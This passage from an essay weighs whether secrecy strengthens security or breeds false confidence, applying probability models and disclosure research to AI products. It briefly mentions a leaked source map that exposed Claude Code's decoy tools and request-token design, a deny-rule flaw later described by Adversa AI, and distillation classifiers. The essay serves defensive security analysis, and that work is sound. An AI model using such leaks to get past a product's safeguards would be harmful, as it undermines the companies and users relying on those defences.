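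*L* = 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)ᴺ

If 1,000 attackers face three layers that each fail 10% of the time, the chance of at least one breach is 63%. With five layers, it falls to 1%. A secret that stops most attackers could be one of those layers, even if it would be a poor defence on its own.

The formula works only if the layers are independent, but a leak can remove several at once. The March source map revealed the decoy tools, the signed summaries and part of the request token's design in a single file. Keeping three secrets in the same program may therefore protect a company little better than keeping one secret there.

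Lohn also models attackers who learn. In this model, a layer stays broken once an attacker beats it, but every attempt risks detection. If each of 15 layers takes about 20 attempts to beat, and each attempt has a 5% chance of detection, the chance that any of 100,000 attackers succeeds is less than 5%. That is strong protection on a server, but on the attacker's own computer the chance of detection is zero, so the attacker will eventually beat any number of layers. Lohn assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, which is reasonable for criminals who fear that defenders are listening but not for programmers who publish plugins.

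Even short-lived secrecy can be useful while a company repairs a flaw. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster and reached more targets when they were based on vulnerabilities published in full rather than disclosed in a limited way. When Anthropic repaired the deny rules, for example, customers could install the fix before Adversa AI described the flaw.

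### Secrecy as a source of false confidence

The opposing argument is that people who rely on a secret stop checking whether anything else works. Schneier says in *Debating Full Disclosure* that the case for keeping flaws secret depends on two false assumptions: that attackers can't find flaws themselves, and that companies will spend money to fix flaws nobody knows about.

Anderson's best example is the hardware that banks use to protect the PINs of cash cards. It had been in use for about 20 years, but few people outside the payment industry had given it any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became "largely ineffective". The earlier lack of published attacks was weak evidence of security, because hardly anyone had been trying to break the hardware. Anderson also describes vendors who told their customers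 that published attacks were "not important", so the customers did nothing.

Two examples from AI products show the same pattern. Stable Diffusion's filter was undocumented, and one company scrambled its API keys to hide them from scanning tools. In both cases, secrecy probably misled the people who relied on the defence more than it hindered attackers.

Companies may also keep more secret than security requires. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes a later article in which Swire distinguishes keeping secrets to stop attackers from keeping them to stay ahead of competitors. Claude Code's unreleased features were worth hiding from competitors, but publishing them wouldn't have made any user less safe. A company that calls both motives "security" makes it harder for customers to judge whether its secrets protect them.

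The argument for secrecy as a layer is strongest for distillation classifiers. Distillers can't inspect them directly, each attempt may expose an account, and the company can change the rules the same day. The argument is weaker but still reasonable for the request token, because Anthropic also checks the customer's login, and a successful imitator costs it some revenue but endangers no one. The false-confidence argument is stronger for embedded keys and for filters whose users need to know what they block. It also applies to the face-checking models in banking apps.
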